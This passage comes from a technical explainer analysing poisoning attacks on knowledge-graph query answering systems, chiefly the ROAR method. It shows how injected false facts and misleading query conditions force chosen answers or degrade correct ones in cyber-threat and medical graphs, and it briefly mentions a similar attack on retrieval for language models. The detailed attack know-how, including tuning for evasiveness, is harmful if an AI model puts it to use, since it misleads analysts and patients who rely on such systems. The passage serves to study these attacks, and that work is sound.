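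Under beam search, unlike exact matching, an attacker can remove a right answer by adding edges. Suppose k is 4 and Mirai has the third-best score as malware that targets BusyBox. If the attacker adds edges from BusyBox to two decoys and both score higher than Mirai, Mirai drops to fifth place and out of the search. Credential-reset then loses its route through Mirai, no matter how well the last link scores. The decoys don't need remedies of their own, so this method suits a degradation attack better than a forced-answer attack. With k at 256, it could take hundreds of edges. This analysis is an inference from the search procedure and assumes that the false edges score highly enough after training.

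### When the system reads existing links as certain

Bai and colleagues' QTO (Query Computation Tree Optimization) stores the score of the best route so far to every entity before moving to the next hop, instead of using a beam. The number of possible combinations of entities grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, but for tree-shaped questions QTO finds the best one without trying them all.

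It also treats existing links differently from CQD. Its score for a link is

- 1 if the edge is in the graph;
- otherwise the predicted probability, with an upper limit of 0.9999.

Since QTO multiplies the scores, an answer scores exactly 1 if and only if the graph contains a complete route to it. Bai and colleagues prove that QTO therefore always finds the answers that exact matching would find. In their test, it ranked all such answers first.

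The same rule gives the injected edge "BusyBox, target-by, Worm-3" a score of 1. If the graph already contains the true edge from Worm-3 to its remedy, the reinstall also gets a total of 1 and outranks every correct answer that depends on even one guessed edge. The margin can be large because the guessed probabilities in QTO tend to be small. The attacker doesn't have to estimate any scores, only complete one route in the graph, as in exact matching.

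This reasoning is an inference from the scoring rule, not the result of an attack on QTO. A right answer with a complete route of its own also scores 1, so the false answer can only tie with it. Completing a false answer's route is therefore most harmful for questions whose right answers depend on missing links, which are the questions people build these systems to answer.

In *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?*, Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built CQD-Hybrid, which combines graph matching with a link predictor like CQD's. They group it with QTO as a solver that uses known links to turn a hard question into an easier one. Once a system does this, most multi-link benchmark questions require only one predicted link. In any hybrid that gives existing links the top score, an injected edge would help a false answer in the same way, because the path to that answer would need one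 fewer predicted link and any low score the predictor would have given the injected link would no longer count.

Two details of QTO increase the effect of a false edge. In a question with negation, QTO scores "does not launch DDoS attacks" as 1 minus the score of the link. A false edge from DDoS to Brickerbot makes that 0, and since QTO multiplies the scores, Brickerbot's total is 0 however well it fits the rest of the question. For these questions, QTO also multiplies all link scores by a whole number from 1 to 10 and caps the result at 1, so a predicted link can rule out an answer this way only if its rescaled score reaches 1. The second detail is that QTO multiplies each predicted probability by the number of known edges the head entity has for that relation, so that several true answers don't have to share a total of 1. If BusyBox has two known target-by edges and the attacker adds a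 third, the score of every other predicted target-by link from BusyBox rises by half, up to the limit, without any retraining.

### What happens when the system has to learn the false edge

CQD's link predictor has to learn a false edge in training, and the 78.2% for single links gives some idea of how well it learns training edges. Those edges were all true, yet the predictor ranked another entity above the right one in more than a fifth of cases. It will probably do worse on a false edge, which fits the other edges less well than a true one does. However, Gregucci and colleagues found that link predictors rely heavily on memorised training edges. If the predictor memorises the false edge too, the gap between 0.6 and 1 in the example becomes much smaller.

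Query embeddings such as GQE and Query2Box have another source of dilution, because they use a single point or box to represent all the malware that targets BusyBox. As a rough model, suppose the point is the average of the set's members. Adding one false member to a set of two moves the point a third of the way towards that member, compared with about 0.5% of the way for a set of 200. On this model, an injected edge does the most damage where an entity has few true edges of the same kind.

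Dilution may be weaker in practice because these systems also train on longer questions. A false edge enters CQD's training data once, as a single link, but it can enter GQE's many more times, as part of every sampled chain or intersection that includes it. The number of such chains depends on the number of anchors that reach the edge multiplied by the number of answers beyond it, the same product that limits the damage in exact matching. A false edge between two well-connected entities could therefore be heavily diluted by true neighbours and still appear in many training questions. Experiments would be needed to determine whether dilution or this repetition has the stronger effect.

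Embedding systems are also less precise on longer chains. Each hop starts from the position that the last one produced, including its error. Bai and colleagues report the following MRRs on FB15k-237 without any attack:

| System | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQE | 0.350 | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| Query2Box | 0.406 | 0.094 | 0.068 |
| QTO | 0.490 | 0.214 | 0.212 |

GQE, Query2Box and QTO all lose more than half their score between one hop and two. QTO uses neither approximate sets nor an incomplete search, which means much of that drop must have another cause. The step from two hops to three is more informative because GQE and Query2Box lose more than a quarter of their remaining score, while QTO loses about 1%.

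This growing error could help a degradation attack, because it leaves the right answer with a smaller lead and a modest shift may be enough to displace it. It could hinder an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, because they have to steer the query towards that answer through the same imprecise steps. In GQE, a shift at the first hop may grow or shrink at the next one, depending on the matrix for that hop's relation.

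### CQD-SHAP: which part of a question raises an answer's rank

The measures from database theory show how much an exact answer depends on each edge. For CQD, *CQD-SHAP* (Abbasi and Heindorf, 2025) applies the Shapley value at a coarser level, to the parts of the question, each consisting of one relation step such as "targets BusyBox". Each part can either use the link predictor or look up existing edges, which score 1 while everything else scores close to 0. The Shapley value of a part is the average number of places an answer gains in the ranking when that part switches from lookup to prediction, over all the orders in which the parts could switch.

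One of their cases asks for pianists who are also rock artists. Paul Weller is a right answer, but the graph contains only his link to rock music and lacks the one to the piano. The four combinations rank him as follows (the 285 isn't in the paper, but the published values imply it):

| Piano part | Rock part | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| lookup | lookup | 56 |
| prediction | lookup | 33 |
| lookup | prediction | 285 |
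| prediction | prediction | 61 |

Switching the piano part from lookup to prediction moves the answer up 23 places if the rock part uses lookup (from rank 56 to 33) and 224 places if the rock part uses prediction (from 285 to 61), an average of +123.5. The same calculation for the rock part gives −128.5, because prediction replaces a known link with a guess. The two values sum to −5, the total change from rank 56 to rank 61. No benchmark question in the study has more than four parts, so computing exact values takes only about 31 milliseconds per answer on FB15k-237.

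Abbasi and Heindorf test whether the part with the highest value matters. The necessity test starts with prediction for all parts and switches the top part back to lookup. The answer should then fall in the ranking if that part was necessary. The sufficiency test starts with lookup for all parts and switches only the top part to prediction, which should make the answer rise. For 3i questions on FB15k-237, MRR fell by 0.37 in the necessity test and rose by 0.42 in the sufficiency test. The best simple alternative, which picks the part with the lowest link score, produced changes of 0.22 and 0.23.

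The comparison with simpler rules is less impressive than it looks. For a question with two parts, the part with the higher Shapley value is always the one that gives the answer a better rank when it alone uses prediction, so no other rule can beat CQD-SHAP on either test. With three or four parts, a win isn't guaranteed, but the method still chooses by the answer's rank, which the tests also measure.

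The changes were much smaller for 3p chains (0.11 and 0.27) than for 3i intersections. Abbasi and Heindorf attribute this to how the scores combine. A chain often has several routes to the answer, so another route can make up for a weak step. An intersection multiplies the scores of its branches, so one low score can greatly reduce an answer's total. This is also why Worm-3 lost clearly once the question had a second branch. On a harder version of FB15k-237, where more questions have several missing links, switching one part changed MRR by less than 0.1 for both shapes.

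### The Time Warner case

Abbasi and Heindorf describe a question whose most important part is, unexpectedly, the one whose link is already in the graph. The question is which films were distributed by subsidiaries of Time Warner, and the right answer they examine is *The Animatrix*. The graph contains the edge from Warner Home Video to the film but lacks the edge from Time Warner to Warner Home Video. The film ranks 9,811th with lookup alone and 14th with prediction for both parts.

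The first part gets a value of −166 even though its link is the missing one, while the second part, whose link exists, gets +9,963. This happens because the graph contains 14 other subsidiaries in the same corporate family as Warner Home Video. Their embeddings are probably close to its embedding, and the predictor gives their links to *The Animatrix* good scores even though the graph has no such edges. The top ten predictions for the first part were all known subsidiaries and the beam width was ten, so Warner Home Video never entered the search. CQD found the right film through the other subsidiaries.

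Arakelyan and colleagues report a similar case. For the query "Which international organisations include Thomas Aquinas's country of nationality?", CQD's top four answers were all correct, but it reached them through the wrong country. Countries with similar memberships can substitute for one another, as the subsidiaries did.

This suggests that the edges on the obvious route may not be the ones an attacker needs to change. Deleting the edge from Warner Home Video to *The Animatrix* might hardly change the film's rank, at least until the system retrains, because its score comes from the neighbours. By the same logic, a false edge to one subsidiary could, after retraining, also affect the scores of films for the others. Neither study tested changed edges, so both points are conjectures.

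CQD-SHAP can't settle them because it attributes an answer's rank to parts of the query, not to single edges. Abbasi and Heindorf leave finding the most influential triples to future work. The method's values also measure how much prediction improves an answer's rank over lookup, so they are poor at detecting injected edges in a hybrid of the two. If false edges complete a route in the graph, lookup alone will normally rank the false answer first or tied for first. Prediction then can't improve its rank, and the values add up to zero or less. The method is more useful for an error such as CQD wrongly ranking Billy Joel first among the rock pianists, where the piano part of the query gets +219 and the rock part +39. An analyst could use these values to find out why he ranked first, but would still have to work out which of the edges around Billy Joel or the piano caused the wrong prediction.

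## The ROAR attack: how it chooses false facts for a query pattern

CQD-SHAP starts from an answer and works out which part of the question raised its rank. An attacker instead has to pick, before the system trains, a few edges that will change the answers to a whole class of questions, including ones nobody has asked yet. ROAR (Reasoning Over Adversarial Representations) is the main published method for doing this against query embeddings such as GQE and Query2Box.

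Xi and colleagues first find where the embeddings would have to be for the attack to succeed, then look for facts that would move them there. Trying edges one at a time isn't practical. With 178,000 entities and 23 relations, the 2023 threat graph allows about four million possible edges out of a single entity, and each trial would mean retraining the system. The attacker also can't simply follow a gradient, because an edge is either in the graph or not.

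### What the attacker knows

In the 2023 version, the attacker has a surrogate graph that contains part of the target graph and knows the type of embedding (for example, boxes or vectors). They don't know the exact networks, the training questions or the questions users will ask. The attacker trains their own copy of the system on questions sampled from the surrogate graph. By default, this copy had two-layer networks for projection and intersection, while the target system had four-layer ones.

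An attacker without a surrogate graph might be able to build one if the system accepts questions from the public. They could pick an entity, ask for everything linked to it through each relation, and repeat this for every entity returned. Xi and colleagues suggest this but leave it to future work. One likely difficulty is that these systems also return predicted links, which the copy would mix with stored facts.

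The surrogate graph in the ROAR tests was the target graph with random edges deleted, which left 70% of the threat graph and half of each of the others. This probably makes the attack look more effective than it would be in practice. The surrogate has no edges that the target lacks, and its missing edges are spread evenly, whereas a real attacker would more likely miss everything from a private source.

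### Where the embeddings have to go

For a forced-answer attack, the attacker samples two sets of questions from the surrogate graph: target questions, which contain the target pattern, and other questions, which don't. They then adjust the embeddings of the pattern's anchors and those anchors' neighbours, and keep all other embeddings fixed. The aim is to minimise

loss = average over target questions of Δ(question, forced answer) + λ × average over other questions of Δ(question, its true answer).

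Δ is the distance between the position the system computes for a question and the embedding of an answer. The effectiveness term, before the plus sign, shrinks as the target questions move towards the forced answer. The evasiveness term, after it, grows if other questions move away from their true answers. λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying unnoticed.

A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose BusyBox is at 2, target-by adds 3 and mitigate-by adds 7. "What mitigates malware that targets BusyBox?" gives 2 + 3 + 7 = 12, the position of credential-reset, and "Which malware targets BusyBox?" gives 2 + 3 = 5, the position of Mirai. The attacker wants the first question to return a reinstall, which is at 15. The second question doesn't contain the mitigate-by hop, so it counts as one of the other questions.

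If BusyBox moves to x, the loss with squared distances is (x − 5)² + λ(x − 2)², and the best position is (5 + 2λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.5, BusyBox goes to 4. The remedy question lands at 14, closer to the reinstall than to credential-reset, and the attack succeeds. However, the malware question lands at 7, two units from Mirai, and may return other malware. With λ = 1, BusyBox goes to 3.5 and the two remedies tie, and with any higher λ the attack fails.

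The evasiveness term may constrain the attack less than it appears to. Most embeddings are fixed, so a question that involves none of the moved entities adds the same amount to the term wherever BusyBox is placed. Only other questions about BusyBox or its neighbours constrain the attack, and a random sample of questions from a graph of 178,000 entities may contain few of those.

The embeddings of neighbours such as Mirai can move too, but that only matters for questions that name those neighbours or have them as answers, because query embeddings don't look up intermediate entities.

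In a degradation attack, the attacker pushes the target questions as far as possible from their true answers while keeping the other questions close to theirs. The effectiveness term therefore becomes a distance to maximise.

### Why this differs from a link-prediction attack

Xi and colleagues compare ROAR with two published attacks on link prediction, which they adapted to the same goal and budget. Both choose false facts that bring the pattern's anchors close to the forced answer, regardless of the questions in which the anchors appear.

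In the example, such an attack would pull BusyBox towards the reinstall at 15. But the system adds 3 and 7 to BusyBox's position before looking for answers, so with BusyBox at 15 the question would land at 25. BusyBox should be at 5, and nothing in the adapted objective would stop it there. The distance also doesn't measure how the anchor's other questions would change. ROAR's loss includes both the hops and these side effects because it runs whole questions through the surrogate system.

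It includes the other branches of a question too. Suppose the analyst also asks for malware that launches DDoS attacks, this branch ends at 5, and intersection averages the two branches. Because the DDoS branch stays at 5, BusyBox now has to move from 2 to 8 to bring the final position to 15, twice as far as before. In this simple model, each additional fixed branch adds three units to the distance. The attacker's sample should therefore include questions with as many branches as real users' questions have, because false facts that work for the pattern alone may not move its anchor far enough in a longer question.

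The comparison is limited, though, because Xi and colleagues designed the adaptations themselves. A stronger adaptation might, for instance, have accounted for the relations along the pattern. ROAR's advantage over these baselines shows that optimising for whole questions helps, but it doesn't rule out that attacks designed for single links could do better.

### From a position back to facts

Once the attacker knows where the embeddings should go, they search for false facts as follows:

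1. They take each entity whose embedding they moved as a possible head, and combine it with every relation and every entity outside the moved group.
2. They discard combinations that don't fit the types in the graph.
3. They project the head's new position along the relation and measure the distance to the tail. A small distance means a good fit.
4. They sort the remaining facts by fit and keep the best ones up to the budget, which was 100 facts by default.

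The attacker runs link prediction as if BusyBox were already at 4, to find which links would look true from there. Target-by leads from 4 to 7, so "BusyBox, target-by, Worm-4" fits well if Worm-4 is at 6.8, and a link to Worm-3, at 8, fits less well. Once the graph contains the Worm-4 edge, training should pull BusyBox towards the position where that edge looks true.

The chosen fact doesn't mention the reinstall, and the reinstall doesn't have to be Worm-4's remedy. Exact matching would add the reinstall to the answers only if the graph linked the new malware to it. If the graph links the reinstall to Worm-3 but not to Worm-4, ROAR still ranks Worm-4 higher, even though choosing it would be useless against a system that only reads existing edges. Xi and colleagues tested ROAR on systems that compute answers from embeddings, so how well its choices would work against a hybrid like QTO remains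 an open question.

ROAR also requires each false edge to start at an anchor of the pattern or at an entity connected to an anchor, which makes sense for a system that computes everything from the anchors. By contrast, *RAG Safety* (2025) describes an attack on systems that retrieve facts for a language model. The attacker follows the question's path to the entity just before the answer and attaches a false answer there.

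### What counts as a plausible fact

In step 2, a candidate passes if the graph already contains the same relation between entities of the same two categories. "DDoS, launch-by, Brickerbot" passes because the graph has other launch-by edges from attacks to malware. "BusyBox, launch-by, credential-reset" fails because no launch-by edge links a product to a remedy.

The constraint also shortens the search. The threat graph in the 2021 paper has 200,028 entities, of which 18,587 are known vulnerabilities. An attacker who wants to link a product to a vulnerability can ignore more than 90% of the entities.

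But a false fact can pass the type check and still be absurd. The check would allow the claim that a Windows-only worm targets BusyBox, although an analyst would probably notice the mistake. The check makes false facts look normal to software that considers only entity types. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) describes a defence called TransT, which gives a fact more weight in training if its entities' types suit the relation. For example, a person suits "was born in Hawaii" better than a book does. ROAR's facts would probably score well on types, but TransT also compares the entities' text descriptions with the relation, which might catch the Windows worm.

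### Local effects and greedy choices

ROAR assumes that a few false facts move the embeddings near the anchor and leave distant ones almost unchanged. For the graph as a whole this is reasonable, since 100 facts are about 0.01% of the 996,000 edges in the 2023 threat graph. Around one entity, however, 100 facts can be a lot. In the 2021 threat graph, the average entity had 8.7 edges. (The anchor there was Android, which presumably has many more.)

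The search also treats Worm-4, at the other end of the false edge, as fixed at 6.8, but training can make the edge look true by moving Worm-4 instead of BusyBox. If BusyBox has many true edges and Worm-4 has few, Worm-4 will probably move further. This weakens the attack and, as a side effect, changes answers to questions about Worm-4. Xi and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that neighbouring embeddings move too, and cite the small effect on other questions as evidence that this doesn't matter much. An average over sampled questions could still hide larger changes close to a false edge.

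A separate problem is that ROAR scores each fact on its own and takes the highest-scoring ones, which ignores their combined effect. The score also measures whether a fact would look true with the anchor at its new position, not how strongly the fact pulls the anchor there. In the example, suppose BusyBox's position is the average of the positions its edges imply, and the malware doesn't move. BusyBox's one true edge, to Mirai, implies 2. An edge to malware at 6.8 implies 3.8, and an edge to malware at 8 implies 5. BusyBox has to get past 3.5 for the reinstall to win. That takes six false edges to malware at 6.8, but only two to malware at 8, which ROAR ranks lower.

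Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and don't settle at a simple average, but true edges will still pull an anchor back. Xi and colleagues note that the false facts only approximate the intended embeddings, and that the attacker may have to repeat the optimisation and the search. They also found that a forced-answer attack could be weaker with 200 false facts than with fewer, which they attribute to interference between facts chosen without regard to each other.

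### Getting the facts into the graph

Xi and colleagues assume that false facts can enter a graph through outside sources, and they cite a study in which AI-generated fake threat reports fooled experts. The assumption is plausible, but their experiments don't test it because they put the false facts directly into the graph. A real attacker would have to write a report, get it accepted as a source, and hope that the extraction software turns it into the intended edge. Adding a hundred facts about one product might take many reports, which could attract attention. The threat graph in the tests is also built from sources that are harder for an outsider to change than a blog: CVE records (a public list of known software vulnerabilities), the ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques and the US National Vulnerability Database.

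An attacker can partly adapt to this by choosing facts that are hard to check. In the 2021 drug experiments, Xi and colleagues considered facts about genes and diseases too easy to verify, so they attached false facts to a category of drugs instead.

### Misleading evidence and the combined attack

A second variant leaves the graph alone and adds a condition to the question. Xi and colleagues' example is an analyst who asks how to mitigate malware that targets BusyBox and launches PDoS attacks, where the attacker wants the answer to be credential-reset. The attacker goes through these steps:

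1. They calculate where an extra condition would have to lie so that its intersection with the original question lands near credential-reset.
2. Starting from credential-reset, they trace edges backwards in the surrogate graph and keep the paths that lie closest to that position. One path leads to a piece of malware called Miori, and from there to remote code execution (RCE), an attack that Miori launches.
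3. They replace Miori with an unnamed entity, which leaves the condition that the malware also launches RCE attacks.

The attacker then has to make their malware show signs of RCE so that the analyst includes RCE as a condition in the query. By default, the attacker can add at most two such conditions.

Under exact matching, an extra condition can only remove answers, so this method could never add credential-reset. It works on query embeddings because they return the nearest entity even if no entity in the graph meets all the conditions. An attacker who can influence the analyst's query can therefore exploit the same intersection that makes a false fact less effective.

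This variant requires more knowledge than the fact-based one because the attacker tailors the evidence to an individual question, even though the general assumptions say that they don't know users' questions. Assuming this knowledge may be realistic for a malware author, who knows what signs the malware leaves and can guess what an analyst will ask. It's harder to justify for an attacker who wants to affect everyone's questions about a product.

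The combined variant alternates between the two methods. The attacker chooses false facts for the current questions, updates the surrogate system on the altered graph, chooses new misleading evidence for the updated system, and repeats these steps until the choices settle. Each round can build on the last, for example when a false fact makes a certain piece of evidence more effective. Errors can also carry over, because poorly chosen facts lead to worse evidence. This variant was the strongest in the main comparisons of both papers.

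### From the 2021 preprint to the 2023 paper

The two ROAR papers share the basic method but differ in several ways that matter when comparing their results:

| | 2021 preprint | 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker in the explanation | knows the system's embeddings and operators | has a partial graph and knows the embedding type |
| Embeddings the attacker moves | the pattern's anchors and the forced answer | the pattern's anchors and their neighbours |
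| Where the search for evidence starts | at the entity nearest the wanted position | at the forced answer |
| Test cases | cyber-threats, drug repurposing | cyber-threats, medicine, two general graphs |
| Default budget | 100 facts and 2 conditions for threats, 400 and 20 for drugs | 100 facts and 2 conditions |

The 2021 explanation assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the system, but in the experiments Xi and colleagues planned the attacks on surrogate models. It doesn't consider an attacker who sees only part of the graph. That restriction came in 2023 and makes the later setting more realistic.

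The attacker could also move the forced answer, as in 2021. In the one-dimensional example, they could move the reinstall from 15 towards 12 instead of moving BusyBox, but this would also affect unrelated questions that have the reinstall as an answer.

In the drug-repurposing case, the user names a drug and a disease, or a drug and a gene, and the system predicts the relation between them. The target pattern covers all drugs in the category "Nervous System", and the attacker wants the system to return the relation "biomarker-of". The false facts attach to the category and reach each drug only indirectly, while the misleading evidence attaches to the drug itself. Xi and colleagues think this is why the evidence worked better. The 2023 medical case uses the same collection of drug data, but users ask for diagnoses and treatments, which makes it closer to the multi-hop questions in the threat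 case.

The 2021 abstract claims a success rate above 99%, and the introduction applies this to both test cases. The results support it only for the combined attack on questions about vulnerabilities, where MRR for the forced answer rose from 0 to 0.99. For questions about mitigations, MRR rose to 0.58. In the drug case, the forced relation ranked first for 46% of drug-disease questions and 44% of drug-gene questions. The 2023 paper's success rate of 0.97 for its medical case is Hits@5 for the combined attack on treatment questions, so it counts a forced answer anywhere in the top five.

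The papers also report different results for misleading evidence. In the 2021 paper, misleading evidence alone couldn't force the chosen answer in the threat graph, which Xi and colleagues attributed to that answer being too remote from the true one. In the 2023 paper, it outperformed false facts in every main test. Starting the search from the chosen answer may explain the improvement, but the graph, the models and the chosen answers also changed, so we can't tell from these results which change made the difference.

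## What ROAR achieved on cyber-threat, medical and general graphs

Xi and colleagues tested the 2023 version of ROAR on four graphs. They added up to 100 false facts to the graph, up to two misleading conditions to each question, or both, and measured how the system's answers changed. The attack often worked, but its success varied greatly with the graph and the form of the question.

### Graphs, systems and questions

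| Graph | Entities | Relation types | Facts | System attacked | Hits@5 without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-threats | 178,000 | 23 | 996,000 | Query2Box | 1.00 (vulnerabilities), 0.99 (mitigations) |
| Medicine | 85,000 | 52 | 5,646,000 | GQE | 0.87 (diagnoses), 0.89 (treatments) |
| Freebase | 15,000 | 237 | 620,000 | KG2E | 0.70 |
| WordNet | 41,000 | 11 | 93,000 | KG2E | 0.89 |

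WordNet is a database of English words and the relations among their meanings. KG2E represents each entity as a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve whose width expresses uncertainty. The Freebase graph is the FB15k-237 extract. The count of 620,000 facts is about twice the number of edges in that benchmark, probably because it includes each edge in both directions.

In the threat graph, a question lists evidence about an incident, such as the affected product or the attack technique, and asks for the vulnerability behind it or a way to mitigate that vulnerability. In the medical graph, the evidence is symptoms, genes and anatomical findings, and the question asks for a diagnosis or a treatment. Mitigation and treatment questions are one hop longer than the other two types because their branches meet at the vulnerability or disease, and a further hop leads to the answer, as in an ip query.

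Xi and colleagues built their questions from templates with one, two, three or five branches, each in three ranges of length. For testing, they appear to have used only the nine templates with two, three or five branches. They used up to 200 questions per template, which gives the 1,800 target questions they report, and another 1,800 questions without the target pattern. Before training, they removed the facts relevant to the test questions from the graph, so the system had to infer part of each answer.

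Each type of question had one target pattern and one forced answer:

| Question type | Anchor of the target pattern | Hops in the pattern | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Google Chrome | 1 | bypass a restriction |
| Mitigation | Google Chrome | 2 | download new Chrome release |
| Diagnosis | sore throat | 1 | cold |
| Treatment | sore throat | 2 | throat lozenges |
| Freebase | Doctor of Medicine (the degree) | 1 | *The Communist Manifesto* |
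| WordNet | United Kingdom | 1 | United States |

Xi and colleagues picked target answers that the system ranked low before the attack. Some of these answers would do little harm, since lozenges are a reasonable suggestion for a sore throat and a new Chrome release fixes many Chrome vulnerabilities. The scores therefore measure how far the attack can move an answer up the ranking, not how dangerous that answer is.

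### How often the forced answer reached the top five

The next table gives Hits@5 for the forced answer. The two baselines are the link-prediction attacks that Xi and colleagues adapted.

| Question type | No attack | Baseline 1 | Baseline 2 | ROAR, false facts | ROAR, misleading evidence | ROAR, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Mitigation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
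| Diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Treatment | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Freebase | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| WordNet | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

With false facts alone, ROAR got the forced answer into the top five for 37% to 86% of target questions. The share of the graph that the attacker added doesn't explain this range. In the medical graph, 100 added facts make up about 0.002% of the total, the smallest share among the four graphs, yet both the 37% and the 86% come from that graph.

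Reaching the top five is also much easier than reaching first place, and the MRR figures make it possible to work out a limit on how often the attack did the latter. For treatment questions, false facts alone gave the forced answer an MRR of 0.59. Let p be the share of questions on which it came first. On the remaining 0.86 − p it came second to fifth, and each of those questions adds at least 1/5 to the sum behind the MRR. So

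p + (0.86 − p)/5 ≤ 0.59,

which means p is at most about 0.52. The same calculation gives at most 25% for diagnoses, where the MRR was 0.27. Even for the combined attack on treatment questions, with its Hits@5 of 0.97, the forced answer can have come first on at most about 65% of questions. Somebody who acts only on the top suggestion would have followed the attacker's advice less often than the Hits@5 figures imply.

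The baselines did much worse, which Xi and colleagues attribute to neither being optimised for whole questions. If so, they should do worst when several hops separate the anchor from the answer, and both did achieve nothing on mitigation questions. But the treatment pattern also has two hops, and the first baseline had its largest gain there. The explanation may be right in general, but something about the medical graph also matters.

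Misleading evidence, which the attacker tailors to each question, worked better than false facts for every question type. Xi and colleagues say the two methods reinforce each other, but the 2023 figures give little support for this at the default budget. If the methods succeeded independently, at least one would have worked on 1 − 0.45 × 0.37, or 83%, of vulnerability questions. The combined attack worked on 71%, and it also fell below the rate expected from independent methods for every other question type.

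False facts and misleading evidence clearly reinforced each other in the 2021 tests. Xi and colleagues found that misleading evidence alone achieved nothing and false facts alone gave the forced vulnerability an MRR of 0.53, but using both raised it to 0.99. False facts can apparently bring a distant answer within reach of the evidence. In the 2023 tests, the evidence could already reach the answer on its own, so false facts could add less.

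### Degradation attacks

In a degradation attack the relevant figure is Hits@5 for the right answer, so lower values mean more damage:

| Question type | No attack | Baseline 1 | Baseline 2 | ROAR, false facts | ROAR, misleading evidence | ROAR, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Mitigation | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
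| Diagnosis | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Treatment | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Freebase | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| WordNet | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

When ROAR attacked the cyber-threat graph with false facts alone, the right answer usually stayed in the top five but often lost first place. For vulnerability questions, Hits@5 fell from 0.98 to 0.72 and MRR from 0.91 to 0.58.

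The large drops under misleading evidence partly reflect the harm false input does to any query system, and only partly a weakness of embeddings. Exact matching on a perfect graph would also drop a right answer that doesn't meet the added conditions. The forced-answer results under misleading evidence show a weakness of embeddings more clearly, because an extra condition could never make exact matching add a wrong answer.

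### Effects on other questions

Xi and colleagues found that ROAR lowered MRR and Hits@5 by no more than 0.05 on questions without the target pattern. One baseline lowered MRR by 0.12 on non-target mitigation questions, which is consistent with its objective having no term that protects other answers.

A score would drop by 0.05 if, for example, 90 of the 1,800 right answers fell from first place to far down the list. But drops of 0.01 or 0.02 may not come from the attack, because retraining alone can change scores a little and the published tables give no range over repeated runs.

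The choice of pattern also makes this test easier for the attacker to pass. The vulnerability pattern is a single hop from Chrome, so any question about vulnerabilities in Chrome is a target question and doesn't count in this test. The longer mitigation pattern leaves more questions about Chrome outside the target set. In the threat graph, MRR fell by 0.04 to 0.05 with this pattern, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 with the vulnerability pattern.

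### More branches weaken the attack

Xi and colleagues found that the attack loses strength as the number of branches grows, if the longest branch stays the same length. In 2023 they broke the results down by query shape only for the combined attack. The 2021 tests also give figures for false facts alone, on questions with three, five or seven branches. The next table shows the MRR that Xi and colleagues report for the forced answer, which was zero before the attack. (The nine values average 0.53, the overall result for vulnerability questions.)

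| Branches | Longest branch: 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

When each branch is one hop long, increasing the number of branches from three to seven cuts the MRR by more than half. Xi and colleagues argue that this happens because each branch constrains the answer, so changing one part of the graph or the question has less influence overall.

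This agrees with the small worked graph, where a false edge on one branch had no effect unless the wrong answer also passed the others. Exact matching, though, rules out any answer that fails even one of seven branches. Here the decline is gradual, which fits a system that blends the positions of its branches. In the one-dimensional example of ROAR, where intersection is an average, the attacker has to move the anchor 7/3 times as far for seven branches as for three. The forced answer can win without meeting most of the conditions if the branch with the false facts shifts the average far enough.

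The 2021 drug-repurposing test supports the same conclusion. The system used each drug's known properties as context, and the attack worked less well on drugs with more known properties. The combined version of the attack was still fairly effective on drugs with over 2,000 properties.

Extra branches protect less against degradation attacks. In the 2021 tests with one-hop branches, false facts lowered the right answer's MRR by 0.35 with three branches and by 0.31 with seven.

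Under exact matching, the number of branches doesn't affect a false edge on the last hop of a mitigation question. Yet in 2023 Xi and colleagues found that more branches also weakened the combined attack on mitigation questions. One likely reason is that ROAR chooses false facts to move the anchors and their neighbours, and adds misleading evidence as another branch, so both have to compete with the remaining branches. An attacker could instead use the 100 facts to attach the same false remedy to 100 Chrome vulnerabilities. ROAR's rules allow such edges if the vulnerabilities are direct neighbours of Chrome, but its search doesn't specifically look for them, and Xi and colleagues don't report which facts it chose.

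### Longer branches elsewhere in the question strengthen the attack

In the table above, the forced answer's MRR for three-branch questions rises from 0.51 to 0.78 when the longest branch has two hops instead of one. The target pattern stays at one hop, so the extra length is in the rest of the question.

Xi and colleagues argue that a long branch is a weaker constraint because each hop adds error to the computed position. The short target pattern then dominates the result.

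But long branches in this graph may also be weak constraints because they match more answers, regardless of embeddings. In the 2021 threat graph, a two-hop branch runs from an attack pattern to a type of software weakness and then to a vulnerability. About 19,000 edges link the 150 types of weakness to vulnerabilities, so a branch through a single weakness matches about 127 vulnerabilities on average. A one-hop branch from a product version matches about five. A wrong answer would therefore be more likely to satisfy the longer branch even under exact matching.

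The results can't separate these two causes. A third hop adds almost nothing in any row of the table, but this isn't clear evidence against accumulating error, because GQE and Query2Box lose far less accuracy at the third hop than at the second even without an attack. Separating the causes would require comparing long and short branches that allow the same number of answers.

The pattern is also limited to forced answers in the 2021 data. When the attack aimed only to make the answer wrong, the damage from false facts didn't rise steadily with branch length. For queries with three branches, MRR fell by 0.35, 0.31 and 0.42 when the longest branch had one, two and three hops.

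### A longer target pattern weakens the attack

Xi and colleagues also tested longer target patterns. Besides Chrome, they used two other anchors: the attack pattern CAPEC-22, two hops from a vulnerability, and the attack technique T1550.001, three hops away. For mitigation questions, each target pattern has one more hop. In general, false facts and misleading evidence both became less effective as the target pattern grew longer.

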